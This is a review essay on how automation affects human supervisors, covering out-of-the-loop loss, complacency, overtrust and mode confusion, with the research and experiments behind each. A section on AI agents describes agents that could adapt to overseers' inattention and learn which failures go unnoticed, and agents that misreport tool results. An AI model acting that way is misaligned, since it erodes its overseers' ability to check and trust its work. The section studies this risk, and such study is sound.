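# How out-of-the-loop performance loss, complacency and mode confusion change as automation becomes more autonomous

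## The four failures and what "more autonomous" means

Automation is machinery or software that does work a person would otherwise do. It seldom removes the person. A plane on autopilot still has a pilot, a car with lane-keeping still has a driver, and an automated chemical plant still has an operator in a control room. Their job is now to choose settings, watch, and step in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have spent decades studying how supervisors fail at this job. Four of these failures are out-of-the-loop performance loss, complacency, overtrust and mode confusion. People in aviation have long asked whether these failures get worse or change form as machines do more on their own. The question has come up again with automated cars and with AI agents, which are AI systems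 that pursue a goal through several actions with little or no human input between them.

### The four failures in one descent

Take an airliner descending towards an airport. The crew has entered the route, the autopilot steers, and an automatic throttle sets the engine power.

In out-of-the-loop performance loss, a captain who has spent twenty minutes watching a descent instead of flying it struggles to take over when ice blocks a speed sensor and the autopilot disconnects. The captain needs several seconds to work out what the aircraft is doing, and the first movements of the controls are clumsy. A crew is complacent if a faulty radio signal slowly leads the autopilot off course and nobody looks at the instruments that would reveal it, though they are in plain view, because the autopilot has always been right before. The crew is overtrusting the autopilot if they leave it to land in a crosswind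 stronger than it can handle, believing that it will cope.

Mode confusion may occur even when the machine is working perfectly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described a cockpit in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who means to set 2.5 degrees while the display is in vertical-speed mode will descend roughly four times as fast as intended.

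### Readiness, checking and two kinds of belief

Out-of-the-loop performance loss occurs when a person who has been supervising a task detects a failure later, diagnoses it less well or takes over more slowly than someone who has been doing the task. A failure that a hands-on pilot would also have missed is therefore not evidence of it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, defined out-of-the-loop work broadly. They included monitoring, supervisory control and passive processing of information, whether the person has to spot a critical event, decide if a process needs intervention, or accept or reject a computer's proposals. By this definition, someone who clicks "approve" all day is out of the loop, just as a pilot on a long cruise is.

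The usual explanation relies on situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the descent, the pilot might see that the airspeed is falling, understand that the engines are at idle, and foresee that the wings will lose lift unless somebody adds power. A pilot can have the first level without the others, for example by reading every dial correctly but not knowing what is wrong.

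Automation can weaken all three by changing the information that reaches the person. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, gave the example of automatic lane keeping, which may leave the driver the view of the road but remove the forces felt through the steering wheel. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. Sarter and Woods, however, were wary of the concept of situation awareness. They regarded it as a label for several distinct activities, including directing attention, mentally simulating the future and tracking several developing problems at once, and they thought the search for an agreed definition was unlikely to help. They have a point, because saying that a crew "lost situation awareness" describes the outcome without identifying which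 of these activities broke down.

Complacency concerns checking. A complacent supervisor checks an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. The word "warrant" is there because no one can check everything, and a supervisor who divides attention sensibly will still miss some failures. In the simplest case, a check is worth making when

*probability of a failure × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check.*

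Suppose a missed fault takes 5,000 minutes to repair, and a one-minute check always finds the fault. If one job in a thousand is faulty, each check saves five minutes of repair on average, so skipping it is careless. If one in ten thousand is faulty, it saves half a minute, which is less than the check takes, so skipping it is reasonable. A fall in checking as a machine improves therefore does not show complacency by itself, and judging whether someone is complacent requires a standard for how much they should check.

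*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* set out such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Unlike in the simple case above, the best strategy for sampling the displays was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, people in an earlier experiment who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the task, and an experimenter who hasn't worked it out can't say much about who was complacent.

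Automation bias is closely related to complacency. It means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem despite evidence of it because the system did not flag it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because an alert recommends it, even though every engine gauge reads normal, makes an error of commission. Ignoring an abnormal gauge because no alert has sounded is an error of omission. Errors of omission are hard to tell apart from complacency in practice, and many researchers treat the two together.

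Overtrust is a belief about the automation's competence, which Lee and Seppelt defined as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Trust here is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It responds to performance, but with a lag, and sometimes it responds to irrelevant features, such as the colours and layout of a screen. Trust also matters more when people know less about the automation. Lee and See wrote in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the automation impractical.

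Overtrust often causes complacency, but either can occur without the other. A pilot who rightly has a rather low opinion of the autopilot may still check it too seldom because the radio and the landing checklist take up all their attention. And a pilot who thinks the autopilot is infallible may check it well if the airline insists on a cross-check every few thousand feet.

Mode confusion, finally, is a mistaken belief about which mode or behaviour setting the system is in, and so about what it will do. The early research on mode errors, as Sarter and Woods recounted, dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors. These reacted only to user input, so losing track of the mode did no harm until the user did something. An advanced autopilot can change mode without a command at that moment, because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude or the software is keeping it out of an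 unsafe configuration, so a pilot can go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from mode error to mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

Mode confusion often results in an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect, but either can occur without the other. A software fault can surprise a pilot who knows which mode is active, and a pilot who is mistaken about the mode may land without noticing anything unexpected.

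Real accidents combine these failures. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system lost its satellite signal and fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. According to Lee and Seppelt, the crew spent more than 24 hours following an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away. They disregarded lights on the shore and the changed colour of the shallow water, and discovered the fault when the ship ran aground. They were wrong about the state of the system, checked it too little, and trusted its display over the evidence outside. It is probably not useful to single out one of these as the cause.

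### Scales of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale of how automated a system is. Researchers still use it in condensed form. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level. The common scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

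| Scheme | What it grades | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who chooses and acts, and what the person learns of it | **1** The person does everything. **2** The computer offers all the options. **3** It narrows them to a few. **4** It recommends one. **5** It carries that one out if the person approves. **6** It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts. **7** It acts, then informs the person. **8** It informs the person only on request. **9** It informs the person only if its program calls for that. **10** It acts and ignores the person. |
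| Parasuraman and colleagues | How far the machine covers each stage of the task | Gathering information; analysing it; choosing an action; carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from low to high. |
| SAE driving levels | Who drives, who watches the road and who takes over | **0** The driver drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. **1** The car steers or controls its speed. **2** It does both while the driver watches the road. **3** It drives in set conditions, and the driver takes over on request. **4** It drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop without the driver. **5** It drives wherever a person could. |

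The steps on these scales differ in kind. Between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the effect of the person doing nothing changes from stopping the action to letting it go ahead. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts in every case, and each higher level only reduces the information the person receives. On the SAE scale, the driver's duties change between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time, whereas a level 3 driver may look away but must be fit to take over when alerted. SAE levels allocate duties rather than grade driving skill, so a very good level 2 car remains at level 2 for as long as the driver has to watch.

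Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to do more than classify automation. They argued that it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and proposed judging a design first by its effects on mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Researchers dispute whether the scales can predict such effects. Replying to a critique by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between predictions and real life. It is safer to use the scales to describe a design than to predict how it will affect the person using it.

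### What "more autonomous" bundles together

"More autonomous" can mean any of five things, which can vary independently. A household thermostat, for example, senses, decides and acts for months without help, but it controls only one boiler by one simple rule, and few people worry about its autonomy.

The scales measure only the **degree of automation**, meaning how many stages the machine covers and how much control it has at each. The most plausible effect of raising it is on readiness, because a person who no longer gathers the facts or chooses the action loses the small steps that keep their mental picture current. One version of this idea is the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. A higher degree might also introduce automation bias, which can occur only when the machine gives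 an alert or a recommendation.

**Reliability** is the share of cases the automation handles correctly. It is separate from how much of the job is automated, since a crude autopilot might do every part of the job and fail every hour. Higher reliability is likely to affect complacency and overtrust, because a long run of successes gives a supervisor little reason to monitor the automation. When failures are rare, the supervisor also gets little practice in handling them, which could hurt readiness. But overtrust means believing the automation is more capable than it is, so better performance reduces overtrust unless trust rises faster.

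The **involvement interval** is the time, or the number of machine actions, between one point of human involvement and the next. An operator who steers an undersea arm through every motion has a very short interval. If the operator instead records the motions for taking a nut off a bolt and runs the whole sequence with one button, the interval for the same job is much longer. Sarter and Woods noted that early cockpit systems gave quick feedback, so pilots tended to catch their mistakes soon. Later flight management systems could fly from takeoff to landing, and a wrong setting might have no visible effect for a long time. Longer intervals could therefore prolong mode confusion and leave a returning supervisor with more to reconstruct. Their link to complacency is less direct, because a supervisor who has no chance to check for an hour is not complacent during that hour, though whoever chose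 the interval may have been.

**Breadth of authority** is the range of things a system may affect. Lee and Seppelt observed that automation lets 8 to 12 people run a cargo ship or tanker that four decades earlier would have needed 30 to 40. Each person's decisions then have wider effects, and fewer colleagues are there to catch a mistake. Mariners working on paper charts check one another's plots and share their doubts, and switching to an electronic chart can end that habit. Breadth therefore mainly affects how much damage a missed failure does. It could also spread checking across too many tasks, or lead someone who has seen the system do one job well to trust it too much on the next.

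The last component is **behaviour that adapts or is hard to predict**, which bears most directly on mode confusion. A system can be hard to predict even if it never learns. Sarter and Woods listed three ways into an autopilot mode known as "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already close to its previous target. They traced a fatal crash at Bangalore partly to this indirect route, which the pilot seems not to have realised he had taken. If a system also changes with experience or software updates, a supervisor's correct understanding of it may become outdated. Supervisors would then have to rely more on trust, in the way Lee and See described, which would leave more room for overtrust.

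None of this settles whether greater autonomy does more harm. For a given amount of use,

*expected harm from missed failures = number of failures × share that people miss × damage per missed failure.*

A new system might fail a tenth as often as the old one, while its supervisors miss 40 per cent of failures instead of 20 per cent and each miss does twice the damage. Harm per hour of use would still fall by 60 per cent, because failures are so much rarer. But if people then ran the system for three times as many hours, total harm would be 20 per cent higher than with the old system.

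## Why theory predicts that the failures will get worse

Theorists who expect greater autonomy to make supervision worse mostly mean that people will miss a larger share of failures, even if good automation seldom fails. They argue that supervising a machine erodes the abilities a supervisor needs, and does so fastest when the machine works well. Some parts of this argument are much stronger than others.

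### Lost practice and harder interventions

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the classic version of this argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants such as refineries, argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks may be an odd assortment, and the hard parts of the job can get harder once the easy parts are gone.

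Bainbridge argued that manual skills, for example, decay when unused, particularly the feel for how much to adjust and when, so an expert who spends long enough only monitoring a plant becomes a novice again. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. If the output swings after an out-of-practice operator takes over, they will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was too big. Something probably is wrong with the plant, because otherwise the automation would still be running it, so the operator has to work with decayed skills in a situation that requires more skill than usual.

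Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People find it easier to recall knowledge they use often, and Bainbridge thought that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. The first automated plants may have hidden the problem, because the operators monitoring them had once run them by hand. Later generations of operators would not have those skills. Bainbridge gave no figures for how fast such skills fade.

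An operator whose skills are intact may still not know what the plant is doing at the moment of takeover. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and decisions about what would happen next, which they could not have got from a single reading. A supervisor who has to take over when an alarm sounds does not have that time. This is probably the strongest part of her argument, because it doesn't assume that skills have decayed over years, and so applies even to an expert who ran the plant by hand the day before.

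Bainbridge also recognized that her argument does not apply to every failure. If a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, the automation can shut it down and nobody has to take over. If a failure unfolds within seconds, even an operator in full manual control would be too slow, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. The problem arises in systems that cannot simply stop, such as aircraft, when a failure leaves a person time to act but not to work out what is happening first. Even then, automation can help by freeing attention. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots reported planning more deeply under autopilot during an aircraft emergency, but less deeply when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft.

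### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Before taking over, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory studies from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She concluded that alarms had to detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice if an alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log does not ensure that they will notice, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

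Recent work on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, partly supports her. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) reviewed decades of research and concluded that vigilance declines rapidly and reliably, and that motivation often doesn't prevent this. But *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found only modest effects. People had more mental lapses as the task went on, but their responses changed little, partly because other changes offset the lapses. A fixed half-hour limit is therefore too simple for monitoring in general, although some decline is likely.

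Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a control system opens a valve wider to make up for a leak, the pressure stays normal until the valve is fully open, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead.

Her most sweeping claim was that the monitor has an impossible task. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so, she argued, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they seem acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decisions. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A pilot who could not calculate the most economical descent can still see that the planned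 one ends short of the runway. The claim is more convincing when the monitor has no independent way to tell whether a result is good.

Bainbridge suggested, as her final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of practice in the normal work of a plant with frequent alarms, but almost none in a plant that rarely needs them to step in. By her reasoning, operators will get less practice as automation becomes more reliable.

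### Endsley's automation conundrum

Endsley (2017) generalised the prediction in *From Here to Autonomy*. She argued that as a system becomes more autonomous, more reliable and able to handle a wider range of conditions, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they have to. She called this the automation conundrum. Because it combines a higher degree of automation with higher reliability, an experiment that varies only one of them doesn't fully test it.

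*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents the main parts of a model that explains this loss. In the model, the situation awareness of a person overseeing an autonomous system depends on attention, engagement and information. Attention falls when a system is reliable, because supervisors come to trust it and turn to any other work they have. Engagement falls because someone who passively watches a decision takes in less than someone who makes it. Information depends on whether the interface shows the system's mode, how close it is to its limits, why it is doing something and what it will do next.

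Designers can influence all of this. They choose the degree of automation for each task, whether it changes over time, and how detailed the operator's commands are, from moving the controls by hand to setting a goal and leaving the rest to the machine. A designer who adds autonomy can also improve the display or hand a task back to the operator from time to time, so the conundrum is not inevitable. Endsley's prediction is most useful as a claim about what happens if everything else stays the same, which it seldom does when a manufacturer replaces one product with another.

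The conundrum also concerns only what operators can do when the automation fails and they have to take over, not how often this happens.

### Automation that acts alone and gives little feedback

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gave a different reason to expect trouble, based on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airline pilots. They found that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users don't fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

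More autonomous systems act without commands more often, almost by definition. Gaps in pilots' understanding also tend to grow, because pilots have more to learn and airlines are under pressure to keep training short. Woods and Sarter reported that when training methods improved, this pressure led people to shorten training instead of using the improvement to build more skill. Weak feedback, by contrast, depends on design, and greater autonomy does not make it inevitable.

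Feedback affects how soon people discover a mistake. Crews generally discovered that they had misunderstood the automation by seeing the aircraft do something odd, such as fly past the point where it should have started descending, rather than from their displays. By then, there might be little time left to recover.

Woods and Sarter also described an "escalation principle", by which people have to monitor, communicate and think more as trouble in the underlying process gets worse. If the automation is awkward to question or redirect, dealing with it adds work at the same time. Clumsy automation can therefore reduce people's workload when it is already low and add to it when it is already high.

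Some later warnings in this tradition concern the damage failures cause more than whether people detect them. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes systems that cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in, and so take actions that would be right somewhere else. The navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* did something similar. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) extends the warning to AI agents and argues that more capable agents have larger consequences when they misbehave. The consequences could be larger even if people detected failures as well as ever.

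Woods and Sarter blamed problems with aircraft automation on poor coordination between people and machines, and rejected both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations. They also found that pilots' expertise usually compensates, so most breakdowns in coordination have no serious consequences. On their account, better feedback could let autonomy grow without more surprises, though it would not address Bainbridge's worry that operators lose practice.

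### The argument extended to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argued that agents need an overseer because testing before release will miss some failures. Agents are meant to be flexible, so developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions as it works, and that is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than the user can review them, and keeps asking for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is called approval fatigue.

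Skills decline over a longer period. Each time a person hands a task to an agent, they get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it. The argument so far is Bainbridge's, applied to agents.

Mitchell and colleagues added that training can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by signals such as what users approve. A tired overseer might approve a thin plan because it reads well, where an alert one would might reject it. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful oversight even harder. Unlike a refinery, an agent might adapt to its overseers' inattention, and might also learn which failures they are unlikely to find.

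The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues described it as potential and did not measure it. Their evidence of declining skills is also rather indirect. Some comes from people who showed reduced brain connectivity when they wrote essays with a language model, and some from developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents. Losing practice at a task because a machine does it is different from losing ability by reviewing the machine's work, and the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" conflates them. A programmer who spends the day closely reading an agent's code may get worse at writing code but better at reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also noted a shift towards training models on feedback from other models. They saw this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem, but it also weakens their loop, because tired people then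 supply less of the training signal.

They answered several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They replied that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas agents take actions for people to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Another objection was that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agreed, but pointed out that users rarely engage with explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust.

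The most important objection was that better alignment, meaning training that makes systems do what people want, will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues replied that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. But total harm can fall even if oversight is still needed, as long as agents improve faster than their overseers decline. Mitchell and colleagues might doubt that agents are improving in the right respects, since they cited a finding by Yin and colleagues that work to improve agents' reasoning made them more prone to invent tools or misreport what tools had returned. That finding is a reason to measure each new system's errors, but it does not show that errors rise overall.

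### When checking less is rational

All these writers treat a fall in checking mainly as a loss. In 2000 the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the real fault may be poor design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them and a later account by Gemma Innes-Jones, in which operators weigh the lower workload from monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, adds that the optimal rate of checking is very hard to define.

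A simple calculation shows how checking less can be the right decision. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a check costs 1 minute and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through costs 1,000 minutes. If *p* is the share of jobs that contain an error, each check saves on average

*p × 0.8 × 1,000 = 800p minutes.*

Checking is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability of an error in a job, is greater than 1/800, or 0.00125. If one job in 1,000 has an error, a supervisor who stops checking is making good use of their time, but an investigator may well call them complacent after an error occurs.

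The threshold changes with the other numbers. If the machine gains authority and an error now wastes 10,000 minutes, checking saves time overall as long as there is at least one error in 8,000 jobs. If an error still wastes 1,000 minutes but the supervisor is out of practice and catches only 30 per cent of errors, checking saves time only if there is at least one error in 300 jobs. Lost skill therefore makes it rational to check less, which means less practice and further loss of skill. A supervisor who overlooks the value of staying in practice can make a series of otherwise sensible decisions and end up not checking at all.

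The supervisor also has to know the error rate. In the original example, checking is worthwhile at one error in 500 jobs, but at that rate a supervisor has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors in the first 200 jobs. A supervisor who has already stopped checking will learn of errors only when they do damage.

Reliable automation does not always make it rational to monitor less. In the flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, people had to look somewhere all the time and could only decide where, so reliability gave them no good reason to look at the automation less. Even so, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency.

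### Why a worse response need not mean more harm

Suppose that supervisors do get much worse at catching errors. In the figures below, also invented, a new system makes a tenth as many errors as an old one, but its supervisors catch 30 per cent of them, while the old system's supervisors caught 80 per cent.

| System | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 actions | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
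| Old | 1% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| New | 0.1% | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| New, with no supervision | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The share of errors that people miss rises from 20 to 70 per cent, so a researcher who measured only how well people respond to failures would correctly report a sharp decline. But total errors fall from 100 to 10, so the number missed falls from 20 to 7. For the same number of actions, total harm rises only if each missed error does more than about 2.9 times (20/7) as much harm as before.

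Even with no supervision, the new system leaves half as many errors as the old one did with fairly good supervision. In general, when

*new error rate < old error rate × share of errors that people used to miss,*

no decline in supervision can bring the number of missed errors per action back to its old level. Here the right-hand side is 1 per cent × 20 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, and the new system's error rate is half that.

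This is more reassuring about frequent, minor errors than about rare, serious ones. Designers are likely to fix the common and well-understood errors first, so those that remain may be unusual, and supervisors have the least practice with unusual failures. The remaining errors may also do more harm. If six of the seven missed errors each do as much harm as before and the seventh does 14 times as much, the new system does as much total harm as the old one. A short record of successful use is weak evidence about whether such an error is coming.

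### Three rival predictions

The theories allow different views of how failure response changes as autonomy increases. The plainest reading of Endsley's conundrum is **steady worsening**, in which each increase in autonomy or reliability reduces the operator's awareness. If so, people in an experiment with several degrees of automation should handle the same failure a little worse at each higher degree. To confirm this, researchers would need to find slower detection, poorer diagnosis or clumsier takeovers, not just less checking.

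Alternatively, most of the loss may come **when machines start choosing actions**, rather than building up gradually as automation increases. People who still make the decision have to understand the situation, however much help they have with gathering and analysing the facts, while people who only receive the decision do not. Bainbridge gave a supporting reason: people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice at working it out. Experiments that vary how much of the task is automated can test this, but they need to include several degrees of automation on each side of the point where machines start choosing actions, because comparing only manual control with full automation cannot show whether the loss is sudden or gradual.

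The problems may also **peak while a person must still take over, then fall once that duty is removed**. They would be worst with a machine that is good enough for its supervisor to relax but still needs one. Bainbridge's plant that shuts itself down is past the peak, as is a driverless car that can stop safely by itself. Endsley implied a similar limit in 2018 when she argued that until autonomous cars outperform human drivers, they need alert drivers who can intervene.

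Testing for a peak requires a measure other than takeover time, which doesn't apply once nobody has a duty to take over. Researchers have to compare total harm per hour or per mile, including harm from failures that the machine handles badly on its own. Some human failures would also remain. A passenger in a driverless car can still be wrong about where it is going, and the technician responsible for a fleet of these cars can still neglect to inspect the brakes.

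## Experiments on how much of the task is automated

Researchers usually test these predictions by building versions of a system that automate different amounts of the task. People work with one version until the researchers make it fail. In an influential 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Participants kept different amounts of control over the decisions, and when the system failed, they had to decide without it.

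Automation lowered participants' situation awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Their design gives this explanation some support because participants had no other task to draw their attention away. But the association between awareness and decision speed does not prove that one affected the other, since passive work could have harmed each separately.

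The experiment encouraged the view that a medium level of automation is best, because it relieves people of some work but keeps them involved. A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates this view. In a control task where the situation kept changing, people had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the machine made the decisions. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the actions.

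### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It tested the lumberjack effect, named after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

The experiments covered tasks as different as air traffic control and running a chemical process, and few reported effect sizes that could be compared. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did. A system counted as more automated if it covered more stages of the task, covered a later stage, or had a higher level of control within a stage. Two conditions tied on performance if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

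To compare the two rankings, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of conditions in an experiment. If there are no ties,

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.*

Tau ranges from −1, when performance got worse with every increase in automation, to 1, when it improved with every increase. Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high automation, and people handle a failure equally well with low and medium but significantly worse with high. Of the three pairs of levels, one is tied, and in the other two performance is worse with more automation. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −.82.

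Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments and used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The *p* in the table is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero in the predicted direction if automation had no effect.

| Measure | Experiments | Rose with automation | No clear trend | Fell with automation | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
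|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | .509 | .0005 |
| Return to manual control | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.242 | .056 |

The benefit for routine performance is well supported. The harm to performance when automation fails is less certain, because only five of the nine experiments on return to manual control found any, and their results ranged from −1 to .33. A two-tailed test would roughly double the *p*-values, to .06 for return to manual control and .10 for situation awareness, both above the conventional threshold of .05. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the theory predicted a direction in advance, but the evidence for a loss of situation awareness is weak enough that its significance depends on which test is used.

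The method also doesn't measure how large the losses are. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether the people with more automation took one second or ten minutes longer to recover. Because non-significant differences count as ties, a small experiment may score 0 even if the automation did affect people. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the trends for this reason.

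The meta-analysis also measured situation awareness very broadly. Some experiments paused the task and asked people what was happening, which is a fairly direct test. Others counted errors of omission or commission, such as following wrong advice, and the meta-analysis treated these as signs of lost awareness too. A person who misses a failure for any reason then scores badly on awareness, so a link between poor awareness and poor failure response would be partly true by definition.

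The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, Air Force personnel with no experience of the task in one, and experts in only three. The lumberjack effect didn't seem to depend on expertise, but three experiments with experts are too few to tell.

### From analysing information to choosing actions

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for signs of the losses being concentrated at one point on the scale. They picked out six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation for choosing actions, and found an average tau for return to manual control of −.90, far stronger than the −.337 for all nine experiments that measured it. This suggests that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation starts choosing actions for them.

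They explained this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. This is much like Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it predicts more specifically where on the scale the problems start.

However, the −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments. Their values for return to manual control in the meta-analysis are −.816 and −1, and both came from Manzey's research group in Berlin. The other four provide data on routine performance, and in one case on situation awareness, but not on how well people took over. The boundary is therefore a promising post hoc hypothesis from the meta-analysis, and it needed testing in new experiments.

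The meta-analysis gave little support to the advice that medium automation is best. Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. Where return to manual control is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

An experiment with a simulated weapons task fits that recommendation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and in the partly automated condition the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This result is about monitoring during normal operation, so it doesn't show how pilots would have handled an automation failure.

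### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

People who are slow to notice an automation failure may still do the job well afterwards. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore and colleagues used a submarine simulation to separate slowness in noticing a failure from difficulty doing the job after it. Participants tracked the positions and headings of other vessels, classified them, marked where each would pass closest, and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommendations on how to classify vessels, and a third had automation that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the automation started giving the second group wrong recommendations and misclassifying vessels for the third.

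People whose automation classified vessels for them were less likely to notice the failure than people who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation. But they showed no loss of situation awareness, and once back in manual control, they did as well as that group. This looks more like a failure to check than a loss of ability. People who receive a recommendation have to respond to it, which gives them a chance to notice that it is wrong, while people whose system has already acted can get on with other work.

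The result also complicates the idea of a boundary, because both automated systems were already on the action side of it. One chose actions and the other also carried them out, and automating this further step still affected how often people noticed the failure. If the loss came entirely from no longer choosing actions, the two groups should have noticed the failure about equally often.

Automation that carried out the actions itself also had an advantage, because it did not harm performance on the other parts of the job. Recommendations improved the automated part but harmed the others, perhaps because people had to read and act on them. A designer who cares only about detecting failures would prefer recommendations, but one who also cares about the other tasks might not.

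*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The students watched aircraft cross a sector and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For half of the students, the automation highlighted all pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the students had to judge which pairs would conflict and separate them. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb.

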